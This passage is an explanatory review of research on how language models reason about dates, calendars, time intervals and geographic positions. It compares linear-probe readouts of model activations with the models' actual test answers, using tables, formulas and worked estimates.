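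Models can also misorder events when the text contains everything they need. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of events in stories. On the pairs it answered, a DeepSeek model was right about 91 per cent of the time, even when either the story or the list of events in the question put the later event first. When both did, its accuracy fell to 74 per cent, and GPT-6 Luna's was 71 per cent. Some of the models' apparent skill at ordering events therefore comes from following the order in which the events are presented.

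### Adding time to a date

The difficulty of calendar arithmetic depends heavily on how the question states the interval. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* by wording the same questions in two ways. One version asks for the date 10 years and 21 days after 26 February 1068, and the other asks for the date 3,674 days after it. The answer to both is 19 March 1078. In the first version, the model can add 10 to the year and then 21 to the day, crossing a single month boundary. In the second, it has to work out how many years fit into 3,674 days, accounting for the leap days of 1068, 1072 and 1076.

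| Typical interval | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years and 1 month | 91.7% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 10 years and 21 days | 74.0% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| 3,674 days | 2.7% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| 7,348 days | 0.9% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| 11,022 days | 0.6% | 7.5% | 8.7% |

These scores come from the models' "non-thinking" mode, but Qwen3-235B still wrote about 70 words on average for the easiest questions and more than 300 for the hardest. Scores would probably be lower if the models had to answer immediately. Some questions may have two defensible answers, since the medieval Julian calendar had more leap years than the modern one, but that can hardly explain a fall from 96 to 32 per cent.

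Adding small numbers on a cycle, such as the days of the week, is much easier for models, even without written steps. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model unfinished sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and counted the day name with the highest probability as the model's answer. Over all 49 combinations of a weekday and a number from one to seven, Llama was right 86 per cent of the time, Qwen 77 and Mistral 59, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing. On 144 similar questions about hours on a clock, they scored 95, 76 and 80 per cent respectively. The models could usually count past the end of a cycle in a single step, although with only 49 weekday questions, chance may have affected those scores.

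Real calendars and clocks have more awkward rules than that. When clocks go forward at 2 a.m., for example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) collects problems about clock changes, time zones, the international date line, week numbers and business days. On 500 questions that a language model wrote and people checked, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8 per cent. Both are small, cheap models from 2025, and GPT-5-nano can reason before answering. Open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 10 and 28 per cent, excluding one that failed to produce usable answers.

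The scoring required an exact match in a set format, which explains part of the low scores but not most of them. When the prompt included the format and the calendar rules, every answer from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a valid form, but only 45 per cent were correct, up from 28 per cent.

Models trained on 60,011 computer-generated problems correctly answered 75 to 87 per cent of new problems from the same generator, but only 37 to 45 per cent of the 500 more naturally worded ones.

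Models also score much higher when they can choose from a list of answers. The same researchers reran TRAM, an older collection covering ten kinds of question about time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2 per cent on the multiple-choice version and 67.0 per cent when it had to write the answer. GPT-5-nano scored 89.4 and 43.6 per cent. A high score on a multiple-choice test of temporal reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can produce a date.

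### How tokenizers cut up dates

One possible cause of errors is the tokenizer, which splits text before it reaches the model's first layer. It may split a written date at points other than the boundaries between day, month and year, which is called date fragmentation. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) measured how badly different tokenizers fragment dates and whether fragmentation is associated with wrong answers.

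They compared each tokenizer with a simple set of rules that always keeps the year, month and day whole and preserves any separators. Their date fragmentation ratio F adds up four penalties:

F = 0.10 · split + 0.10 · delimiter + 0.05 · (N − N_b) + 0.30 · θ

Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a year, month or day and 0 if it doesn't, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of tokens it produces and N_b the number the rules produce. The last quantity, θ, measures how different the two sets of tokens are:

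θ = 1 − (t · b) / (|t| |b|)

where t and b are vectors that count how often each token occurs in the tokenizer's version and in the rules' version. If the two versions are identical θ is 0, and if they have no token in common it is 1.

In the American order without separators, 27 October 1606 is written 10271606. The rules split this into three tokens, "10", "27" and "1606". Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which also gives three tokens, "102", "716" and "06". The first contains the month and the first digit of the day, the second contains the other digit of the day and the first two digits of the year, and the third contains the year's last two digits. The split penalty is therefore 0.10. There were no separators to lose and the number of tokens is the same, so the next two penalties are zero. No token appears in both versions, so θ is 1 and adds 0.30, for a total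 of 0.40.

The average ratio over many dates was 0.15 for OLMo (a family of open research models), 0.29 for both Llama 3 and GPT-4o, 0.55 for Qwen (whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits), and 0.63 for Llama 2. These rankings are rough, because Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the ratio rigorously, and some of their values don't fit their formula. For example, for the same date cut into eight single digits, the formula gives 0.65 but the paper lists 0.55.

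### Whether fragmentation goes with wrong answers

To test the link with accuracy, Bhatia and colleagues put questions from existing collections into several date formats, producing 6,500 examples. The set had 3,000 questions about a passage of text (which team someone played for on a given date), 1,500 on whether two differently written dates were the same, and 2,000 on finding the date a given interval before or after another. Where a date such as 5/4/2025 could mean April or May, they accepted both answers.

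| Model | Questions about a passage | Same date or not | Date arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.2% | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.6% | 94.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 90.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.2% | 89.0% | 31.3% |

Even the smallest model did well at matching dates, though the set seems to contain more matching than non-matching pairs, which would favor models that tend to answer yes. All the models did much worse at arithmetic. OLMo, whose tokenizer fragments dates least, did best at it.

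Accuracy tended to be lower when the fragmentation ratio was higher. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Every model did better when the date had separators. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 71.2 per cent with dates such as 27/10/1606 and 61.2 per cent with dates such as 27101606.

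The correlation across periods is weak evidence that fragmentation causes the errors, because dates far from the present are also rarer in the training data. Llama 3's tokenizer fragments dates after 2025 only slightly more than dates from 2010 to 2025 (ratios of 0.30 and 0.27), but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 50.5 per cent on the earlier dates to 42.8 per cent on the later ones. Rarity probably explains most of that drop. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) later found in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that fragmentation was almost unrelated to date-arithmetic accuracy in English (−0.17) but very strongly related to it in Hausa (−0.97).

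### How models put the pieces back together

If fragmentation does little harm in English, the model must be able to reassemble the date. Bhatia and colleagues looked for the layer where this happens in four Qwen2.5 models. They made 1,000 pairs of dates for each of three periods. The two dates in each pair were in different formats, and in half the pairs they were the same date. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the question to classify the pair as "same date" or "different date". They recorded the first layer at which the probe was right at least 80 per cent of the time.

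| Model | 1600–2010 | 2010–2025 | 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | layer 12 | never | layer 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | layer 15 | layer 16 | layer 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 8 | layer 21 | layer 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 4 | layer 17 | layer 4 |

For past and future dates, the largest model reached the threshold about 14 per cent of the way through its layers and the smallest only halfway through. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models repair fragmented dates sooner. The results for 2010 to 2025 don't fit this well, because the three larger models all needed 57 to 61 per cent of their layers for these dates, which are the most familiar. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the shared prefix "20" takes extra work to recombine. The test may also have been harder for this period. Two random dates from a span of four centuries almost always have clearly different years, so a probe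 can tell them apart without the day or month, whereas two dates from a span of 15 years look much more alike.

Bhatia and colleagues also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines date fragments. At each layer and each token in the prompt, they computed how strongly the activation pointed to each fragment, or to the answer "yes", as the next token. They then replaced tokens in the prompt with unrelated ones and measured how far the probability of each fragment or answer fell. They combined the two measurements into a score for every possible sequence of fragments and took the highest-scoring sequence as the model's path.

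When asked whether 03122025 is a valid date, the model followed the path "25", "220", "031", "yes", all within layers 26 and 27. Across 100 dates in six formats, the order of the date parts varied with the format and was mostly not year, month, day. The method is new and Bhatia and colleagues did not validate it, so the particular paths are uncertain. Still, both experiments suggest that a model can identify a date without ever having its year, month and day as separate tokens.

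### Converting to another calendar

A model that can identify a Gregorian date still has to learn separately how to convert it to another calendar. Japan, for example, numbers years from the start of each emperor's reign as well as by the Gregorian calendar. The Heisei era began in 1989, so 1992 is Heisei 4, and subtracting 1988 converts any year in that era. The Reiwa era began on 1 May 2019, and from then on the number to subtract is 2018. Accurately encoding the year 1992 in a model's activations doesn't supply the number to subtract or the date when it changes.

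In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues tested eleven models on Japanese calendar years. The prompts included worked examples and asked for only the answer. The five models built for Japanese, along with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, converted Gregorian years to Japanese ones almost perfectly. Llama-2-13B was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Llama-2-7B did much worse, despite its probe score of 0.79 for year of death.

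Adding ten years across a change of era was harder. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7, but several models answered Heisei 37, a year that never existed. The test had 500 questions for each change of era. The English-centred models scored close to zero on almost everything, while one Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, scored 99 per cent on the change from Heisei to Reiwa. Its training text is public, and its accuracy correlated strongly with how often the years of the later era appear in that text (0.996, though over only four changes of era).

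Sasaki and colleagues also asked models for the birth years of 300 Japanese people from each era in both calendars. The figure skater Mao Asada, for example, was born in 1990, or Heisei 2. Every model did better in the Gregorian calendar, including those that converted years almost perfectly when given them. A model may thus be able to recall someone's birth year and to convert years between calendars, but still fail to do both in one answer.

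Converting dates between calendars is harder still. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on moving forwards or backwards from a date and giving the result in another calendar. Each conversion was between the Gregorian calendar and the Islamic, Hebrew, Persian, Chinese lunar or Indian Shaka calendar. Average accuracy was 34.5 per cent, even though the models could write out their working, and it was lower for conversions into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. A system that wrote and ran code with a conversion tool scored 95.3 per cent.

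### Where the answers fall short of the probes

Models don't do clearly worse at recall and simple ordering than the probe scores would suggest. GPT-4.1 put about 94 per cent of pairs of twentieth-century events in the right order. Dates as inaccurate as those from Barenholtz's probe on Llama-2-7b, which had a median error of 95 years, would put far fewer in order. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 outperforms a probe of its own activations, because the models differ and the events were ones that GPT-4.1 could date correctly. But there is no sign that the model encodes dates well and then fails to compare them. Models get many long lists wrong mainly because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong.

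Models clearly fall short when they count in days or convert between calendars. Qwen2.5-7B's activations distinguish matching from non-matching dates with at least 80 per cent accuracy, yet the model answered only 41 per cent of the date-arithmetic questions correctly. Recognizing a match is a weaker test than recovering an exact day, so an imprecise encoding of the date could still cause some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues' rewritten questions make this unlikely to be the main cause. When they gave the interval in days alone instead of years and days, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by two thirds, even though the starting date was the same.

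## The view that the two scores are not comparable

Part of the difference between a probe score and a test score may come from how researchers measure them. An R² of 0.911 for the whole world still allows errors much larger than the roughly two degrees of latitude that separate Portland and Toronto. On this view, someone who worked out the test answers from the probe's estimates would often be wrong too. The two scores also tend to come from different models, names and prompts, and a test may mark an answer wrong because of its format.

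### How often a good probe would get the order right

Gurnee and Tegmark don't report how often their probe would put two people's deaths in the right order, but one can estimate it from R². Suppose the probe's errors are normally distributed, equally large for everyone, and unrelated from one person to the next. If s is the standard deviation of the true years of death, the standard deviation of the errors is σ = s · √(1 − R²), and the error in the difference between two people is √2 times as large. For two people who died g years apart, the chance of getting the order right is

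Φ( g / (√2 · σ) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probe on Llama-2-70b had an R² of 0.835 for historical figures. If s is 500 years, σ is about 203 years and the error in a difference is about 287 years.

| Years between the two deaths | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 675 (Dante and Sagan) | 99% |

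The 500 years used for s is an assumption, but the make-up of the dataset limits how far off it can be. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people for each decade of death, so their 37,539 people must fill at least 107 decades, which makes s at least 310 years. If the deaths were spread evenly over all 3,000 years, s would be about 870. With these two values, the probe would correctly order two people who died 100 years apart 71 and 58 per cent of the time, respectively, instead of 64. Barenholtz's median error of 95 years, measured on the smaller Llama-2-7b, suggests about 69 per cent. In every case, a probe whose score looks excellent would often get the order wrong for people who died a century apart.

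Tests usually pair people at random, so many pairs are much further apart than that. For random pairs, the share in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, the measure used earlier for GPT-4.1's lists of events. Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001), in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions*, give the standard relation τ = (2/π) · arcsin ρ for two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ. The correlation between a well-fitted regression's predictions and the true values is √R², so

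share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

An R² of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of 0.894, whose arcsine is 1.107 radians. A probe with that R² would get 85 per cent of random pairs right and about one in seven wrong.

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published comparison. Its probes on Llama-3-8B had an R² above 0.8 for years of birth, years of death and latitudes. The model answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time when asked which of two people was born or died first, and 56 per cent of the time when asked which of two places has the higher latitude. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe's accuracy is estimated at 85 per cent, which is about 10 points higher than the model's on dates and 29 points higher on latitude.

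The estimate of 85 per cent depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which real dates don't follow. In a deliberately lopsided collection, nine people in ten might have died around 1900 and the rest around AD 1, with a standard deviation of 60 years in each group. A probe could reach an R² of 0.80 mostly by telling ancient people from modern ones. Its errors would have a standard deviation of about 256 years, and it would correctly order only 57 per cent of pairs from the same group. It would correctly order about 65 per cent of all pairs, which is below Llama-3-8B's score on dates. Latitudes are lopsided too, since most well-known places are in the northern hemisphere. Testing whether a probe would beat the model therefore requires the probe's actual predictions.

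Even so, noise probably isn't the main reason for Llama-3-8B's mistakes. El-Shangiti and colleagues first asked the model for each year or latitude, then built the comparisons only from people and places for which it had answered correctly (to the whole degree, for latitude). Comparing those stated values would have given the right answer almost every time. The model could evidently produce more precise values than the probe recovered, but its comparisons didn't reflect that precision.

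### Different models, names and prompts

Most comparisons between probe scores and answers are much less closely matched than this one. For Llama-2-70b, the probe score and the answers about directions may even come from different versions of the model. The probe score also covers many obscure places, while the direction test covers mostly famous cities. This difference probably makes the gap between the probe score and the answers look smaller than it is, because a probe would likely do better on famous cities than on the whole collection.

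Other studies make the probe's task easier by leaving out difficult items. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after removing about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, those for which the model had named the wrong country. Before fitting their probes, El-Shangiti and colleagues removed people and places that appeared in comparisons the model had got wrong. Their R² was therefore measured on an easier set of items than the 75 and 56 per cent were.

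The difference in prompts seems to matter less. Gurnee and Tegmark usually gave the model only a name, whereas a test question contains two names and an instruction. But El-Shangiti and colleagues read the activations from the comparison question itself and still got an R² above 0.8, so adding a second name doesn't destroy the information.

### Answers in the wrong form

The wording of a question can affect a score more than the model's knowledge does. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried ten wordings of the question about who was born first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58 per cent with the best wording, which asked for "Yes" or "No", but only 4 to 9 per cent with the four that asked for "True" or "False", or "Correct" or "Incorrect". Guessing could score 50 per cent, and the scoring required an exact match, so most of the answers to those four were probably in the wrong form. Llama-3-8B's score ranged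 from 50 to 76 per cent across the wordings, so the 75 per cent quoted above reflects a favourable choice of wording.

A model can also give every answer in the right form and still score no better than chance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The model answered "YES" every time and so scored exactly 50 per cent, although a linear probe could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones very well.

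To find out where the information was lost, Villuri and colleagues looked at the scores the model assigns to possible next words. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but in a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its lead was larger for the valid one 89 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for the probe was 96 per cent. When they counted an answer as "YES" only if its lead exceeded a cut-off chosen on arguments of other structures, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Most of what the probe seemed to reveal was therefore already present in the model's output scores, but a strong tendency to answer "YES" hid it.

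The larger Qwen3-8B had a different problem. With unrestricted output, it gave neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of the 1,200 cases and scored 84.8 per cent. Restricting it to those two words raised the score to about 94 per cent.

Similar biases affect the geography tests. For example, Llama-3.1-8B tends to answer "no" to questions about English wards. Correcting the cut-off for a "yes" answer might raise its near-chance scores, but only if how strongly it favors "yes" over "no" carries some information about where the wards are.

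A spatial task in Villuri and colleagues' study suggests that such corrections would not close the whole gap. They described an ant's moves on a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up") and asked whether it ended at a given position. On short paths, the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" ranked a correct position above a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a probe. Moving the cut-off can't close that gap, because it doesn't change the ranking. On longer paths, both figures were close to 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

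### A fairer comparison

For a fair test, both scores should come from the same model and the same questions. For example, the researcher would ask the model which of two cities lies further north and record each city's activation as the model processes that question. A probe fitted on other cities would convert the activations into coordinates. The researcher would then compute an answer from the coordinates, using subtraction for order, the haversine formula for distance, or the bearing formula for direction, and mark it and the model's own answer against the same key.

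The marking rule could change how the two scores compare. Truong and colleagues accept a distance if it is within 5 per cent of the true value, or within 5 km for short distances. For two cities 2,000 km apart, that allows an error of 100 km. Barenholtz measured a median probe error of 760 km. If errors are normally distributed, equally large in every direction and independent between cities, a probe with that median error would get only about 9 per cent of such distances right. A model that scored 9 per cent on those questions would therefore be doing as well as its probe.

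However, a probe's errors for different places may be related. If it places all of Portugal 300 km too far west, the distances between Portuguese towns are unaffected. Estimates that treat errors as unrelated are therefore probably too pessimistic for neighbouring places, which is another reason to apply the formula to the probe's actual outputs.

The model's answers need to be scored with the same care. *Inside-Out* (2025) credits a model with hidden knowledge only if a method that reads its internal states scores candidate answers clearly better, on the same questions, than any method that uses its output probabilities. By that standard, Qwen3-0.6B's constant "YES" answers would be mostly a problem of output, because its output probabilities contained most of the information.

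In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) made much of this comparison for plain numbers. They asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also fitted a linear probe to estimate the logarithm of each number, and compared the two estimates to answer the same question.

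For Mistral-7B, the probe had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 per cent. Yet across the models, comparing the probes' estimates was no better than guessing at which of two numbers was larger when they were within about 15 per cent of each other. A nearly perfect R² can therefore go with chance-level answers on close pairs. The probes' answers and the models' own answers still differed overall. The probes' estimates reliably gave the right order for numbers that differed by more than a factor of two, while the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time over all pairs.

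Some of that remaining gap came from the format of the prompt. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever the numbers were. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the prompt's single worked example, Llama-2 switched to always naming the first, because it was copying the position of the example's answer. Using up to five examples, with the right answer alternating between first and second place, improved every model and largely removed this bias in both Llama-2 and Mistral. When the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other, the small models still did no better than guessing.

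Yuchi and colleagues also found that a probe's estimates can understate what a model has computed. They fitted a second probe to the activation at the end of the question, to predict which of two numbers was larger. It was right 94 to 99 per cent of the time, and in four of the seven models it did much better on pairs of close numbers than comparing the first probe's estimates of each number. A probe's position estimates therefore don't set an upper limit on how well the model could answer.

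### Where noise stops explaining the errors

Portland and Toronto are so close in latitude that they make a good test of how much noise can explain. The probes that jacob_drori fitted to Llama-3-8B-Instruct predict a position on a three-dimensional globe. On places left out of the fitting, the average distance between the true and predicted positions, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 861 km).

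We again assume that the errors are normal and unrelated between cities. If they are also equally large north–south and east–west, an average error of 861 km corresponds to a standard deviation of about 687 km in each direction, and about 972 km for the difference between two cities. Toronto is about 208 km further south than Portland, so the probe would place it further south about 58 per cent of the time. If part of the error is above or below the Earth's surface, the figure rises to about 61 per cent. San Antonio is about 344 km further south than Tijuana, which gives about 64 per cent. Errors are probably smaller for famous cities than for the average place, which would raise both figures.

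A model that relied on positions as noisy as the probe's would get each of these two questions right slightly more often than not, or about 37 times out of 60 in total. In Fulman and colleagues' test, the three models together gave 4 correct answers out of 60, all of them about Tijuana and San Antonio.

Because the models mostly repeated themselves, the 60 answers amount to only six separate results, one for each model and question. The chance that all six would be mostly wrong is about 0.3 per cent if the three models' errors were unrelated, and about 15 per cent if all three had picked up the same errors from similar training texts. The correct answer for Toronto also depends on how one defines direction.

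Another pair from the same test makes noise a less likely explanation. Houston is only about 37 km further north than San Antonio, so a noisy map would give the right answer barely more than half the time, but the models got that question right 24 times out of 30. They did far worse on Tijuana and San Antonio, where the difference in latitude is nine times as large and southeast is correct on either definition of direction. If noise were the cause, the pair with the larger difference should have been easier.

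The errors also fall in the direction that hierarchical bias predicts. Texas is in the United States, most of which lies north of Mexico, and the models' usual wrong answer placed San Antonio northeast of Tijuana. Random errors in position should not follow national borders. Noise can explain near-chance answers about close pairs and many errors in exact distances, but a consistent bias towards the wrong answer requires another cause in how the model reaches it.

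## The view that the probe finds a quantity the model does not use

Researchers fit a probe to the true coordinates or dates, so it will use any numbers in an activation that help predict them, whatever the model uses those numbers for. It could calculate a place's latitude from its country, language or climate, which the model encodes for other reasons. The map would then exist only in the probe's weights, and that would help explain why the model can't identify which of two cities is further north.

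### Building a latitude from countries

Gurnee and Tegmark described a simple way in which this could happen. Suppose the model has a vector f_c for each country c and adds it to the activation of every place in that country. Suppose also that these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to everything else in the activation. The activation then encodes which country a place is in, but nothing about where that country is. Latitudes still come out in three steps:

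1. Take the average latitude φ̄_c of each country's places in the fitting set.
2. Multiply each country's vector by that average and add up the results, which gives the probe's weights: w = Σ φ̄_c · f_c.
3. Apply the weights to the activation a of a new place. Every term vanishes except the one for the place's own country, so w · a = φ̄_c.

A probe that recovered only a place's country would give Lille, at 50.6° N, and Marseille, at 43.3° N, the same average latitude for France, but it would still score extremely well. Barenholtz predicted the position of each place in the world collection from the average coordinates of its true country, and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.911 for the probe on Llama-2-70b. Differences between countries make up nearly all the variance on a world map, so a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a model encodes anything finer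 than the country. Likewise, predicting every historical figure's year of death from the average for their century gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places.

### Holding out whole countries

If the model encoded only the country, a probe should fail on any country missing from the data it was fitted on. If Norway were missing, for example, nothing in the data would lead the regression to give Norway's vector any weight, and it would put every Norwegian town near the average position of the other places. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by fitting probes with one country left out each time and scoring each probe on the missing country. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods of time. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70b, where random guessing gives 0.5.

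| Collection | Block left out | Error with the block in the fitting data | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for places around the world more than doubled when a country was left out of the probe's training data, but it stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction on the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as "weak evidence" that the model does encode positions, and that the probe memorizes only how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

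They also pointed out a gap in the test: the model's features need not follow national borders. If the model had a feature for Scandinavia, a probe could learn its latitude from Sweden and Denmark and apply it to Norway. The probe would then place Norwegian towns in roughly the right direction but in the wrong location, which is the pattern they found. The small increases for dates could have a similar cause, since a missing century has neighbours on both sides and a feature for a period such as the Renaissance would span more than one century.

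Barenholtz removed the neighbours as well, by leaving out whole continents. The probes on Llama-2-7b then did worse than predicting the average position, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For half of the places in the Americas, the predicted longitude was off by more than 150 degrees. Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. The median error for the three middle periods was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years for a random split. At the ends of the timeline, where the probes had to extrapolate, it rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest.

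Even this doesn't show that the model lacks a map. If the model encodes position in waves, as Karkada and colleagues argue, the regression fits a weighted sum of those waves to the latitudes of the places in its training data, but doesn't constrain that sum elsewhere. A probe could therefore fail on a continent it wasn't trained on, even if the model's map covers that continent.

Barenholtz also subtracted from Llama-2-7b's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. The probe's R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less. Only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance in position lies within countries, so there was little left to recover, and the fall doesn't prove that the activations encoded only the country. A probe fitted to what remained still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A model that encoded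 only the country could not produce that order, but one with features for provinces and regions could. Because latitude varies mainly between countries, the subtraction would also have removed most of a true latitude code, so the result can't show whether the model has such a code or only features for countries, provinces and regions.

Barenholtz argues more broadly that associations between words can explain much of what probes recover. The strongest evidence comes from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. Without any network processing the name, these vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7b scored about 0.90 and 0.82. Barenholtz concludes that a high probe score isn't enough to distinguish a model of the world from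 word associations, but does not claim that language models have no model of the world. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Each vector is already tied to a particular place or person, whereas a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as the collections largely do. The largest language model tested was Llama-2-7b, and none of the tests show whether a model uses what a probe can read.

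### Information that a network does not need

Networks often encode things that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Probes did about equally well (80 to 83 per cent) on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses.

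Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance. In a second experiment, networks had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it far more often than chance. Larger networks encoded more of this irrelevant information than smaller ones. Llama-2's activations contain thousands of numbers each, many more than any that Ravichander and colleagues tested.

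A code for time can also form without any task that requires it. Karkada and colleagues took counts of how often words occur together in Wikipedia and deleted those for pairs of months. Word vectors computed from the remaining counts still arranged the months in a circle, because many other words are seasonal ("ski" tends to appear with December, "beach" with August).

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. They fed two numbers through a random transformation and then through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. This can't fully explain the results for place names, because the two numbers determined the network's input by a smooth formula,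 whereas the spelling of "Lille" gives little information about where Lille is. Also, the real models they tested were vision models. Still, the result shows that a good linear readout may be weak evidence of what a network has learned.

Information can also be readable at one point in a network but affect the output at another. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the count from certain activations in the last layer, although replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. Replacing middle-layer activations did change the answer, though probes recovered little from them.

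Language models may still use position, since knowing roughly where a place is helps with predicting text. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single neurons in Llama-2-7b that respond to location, some of the predictions that worsened most were codes for types of climate and the word "Europe" in sentences about the tallest volcano or the oldest city. But a model can make predictions like these from the region alone, without a latitude precise enough to compare Portland with Toronto.

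### Why an unpenalised probe can point the wrong way

Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity with an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as the new value requires. If it does, the model causally uses the quantity. A probe's weights give a candidate direction in activation space for the intervention. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that a probe can decode a quantity very accurately even though changing the activation along its direction has almost no effect on the answer. The probe that fails in this way is fitted by ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty (α = 0).

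The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Any activation can be described by its coordinates along principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Because they are uncorrelated, the weight on each component can be worked out separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of item j along one component and yⱼ its birth year, both measured from their averages. The weight w on that component minimizes

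Σ(w · zⱼ − yⱼ)² + αw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of items, n, gives

w = cov(z, y) / (s² + α/n)

where cov(z, y) is the covariance of the coordinate with the birth year and s² is the coordinate's variance.

A component unrelated to birth years will still typically have a covariance with them of about s · s_y / √n in a finite sample, where s_y is the standard deviation of the birth years. With no penalty, the weight is this covariance divided by s², or about s_y / (s√n), which grows without limit as the activations vary less along the component. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below α/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero as s does.

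The table works this out for three invented components, with n = 8,000, s_y = 1 and a penalty of 10,000.

| Component | s | Covariance with birth year | Weight, no penalty | Weight, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to birth year | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated, low variance | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the useless low-variance component gets almost four times the weight of the useful one. This hardly affects the predictions, because a component contributes its weight times its coordinate, and 1.1 times 0.01 is only 0.011. If many of an activation's thousands of components vary very little, they can dominate the probe's direction even though the useful components account for most of its predictions.

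### Birth years in Llama-2-7b

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b with the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the activation at the last token of the name, at layer 8. The next digit gives the decade of birth, so they computed an average predicted decade by weighting each of the ten digits by the model's probability for it.

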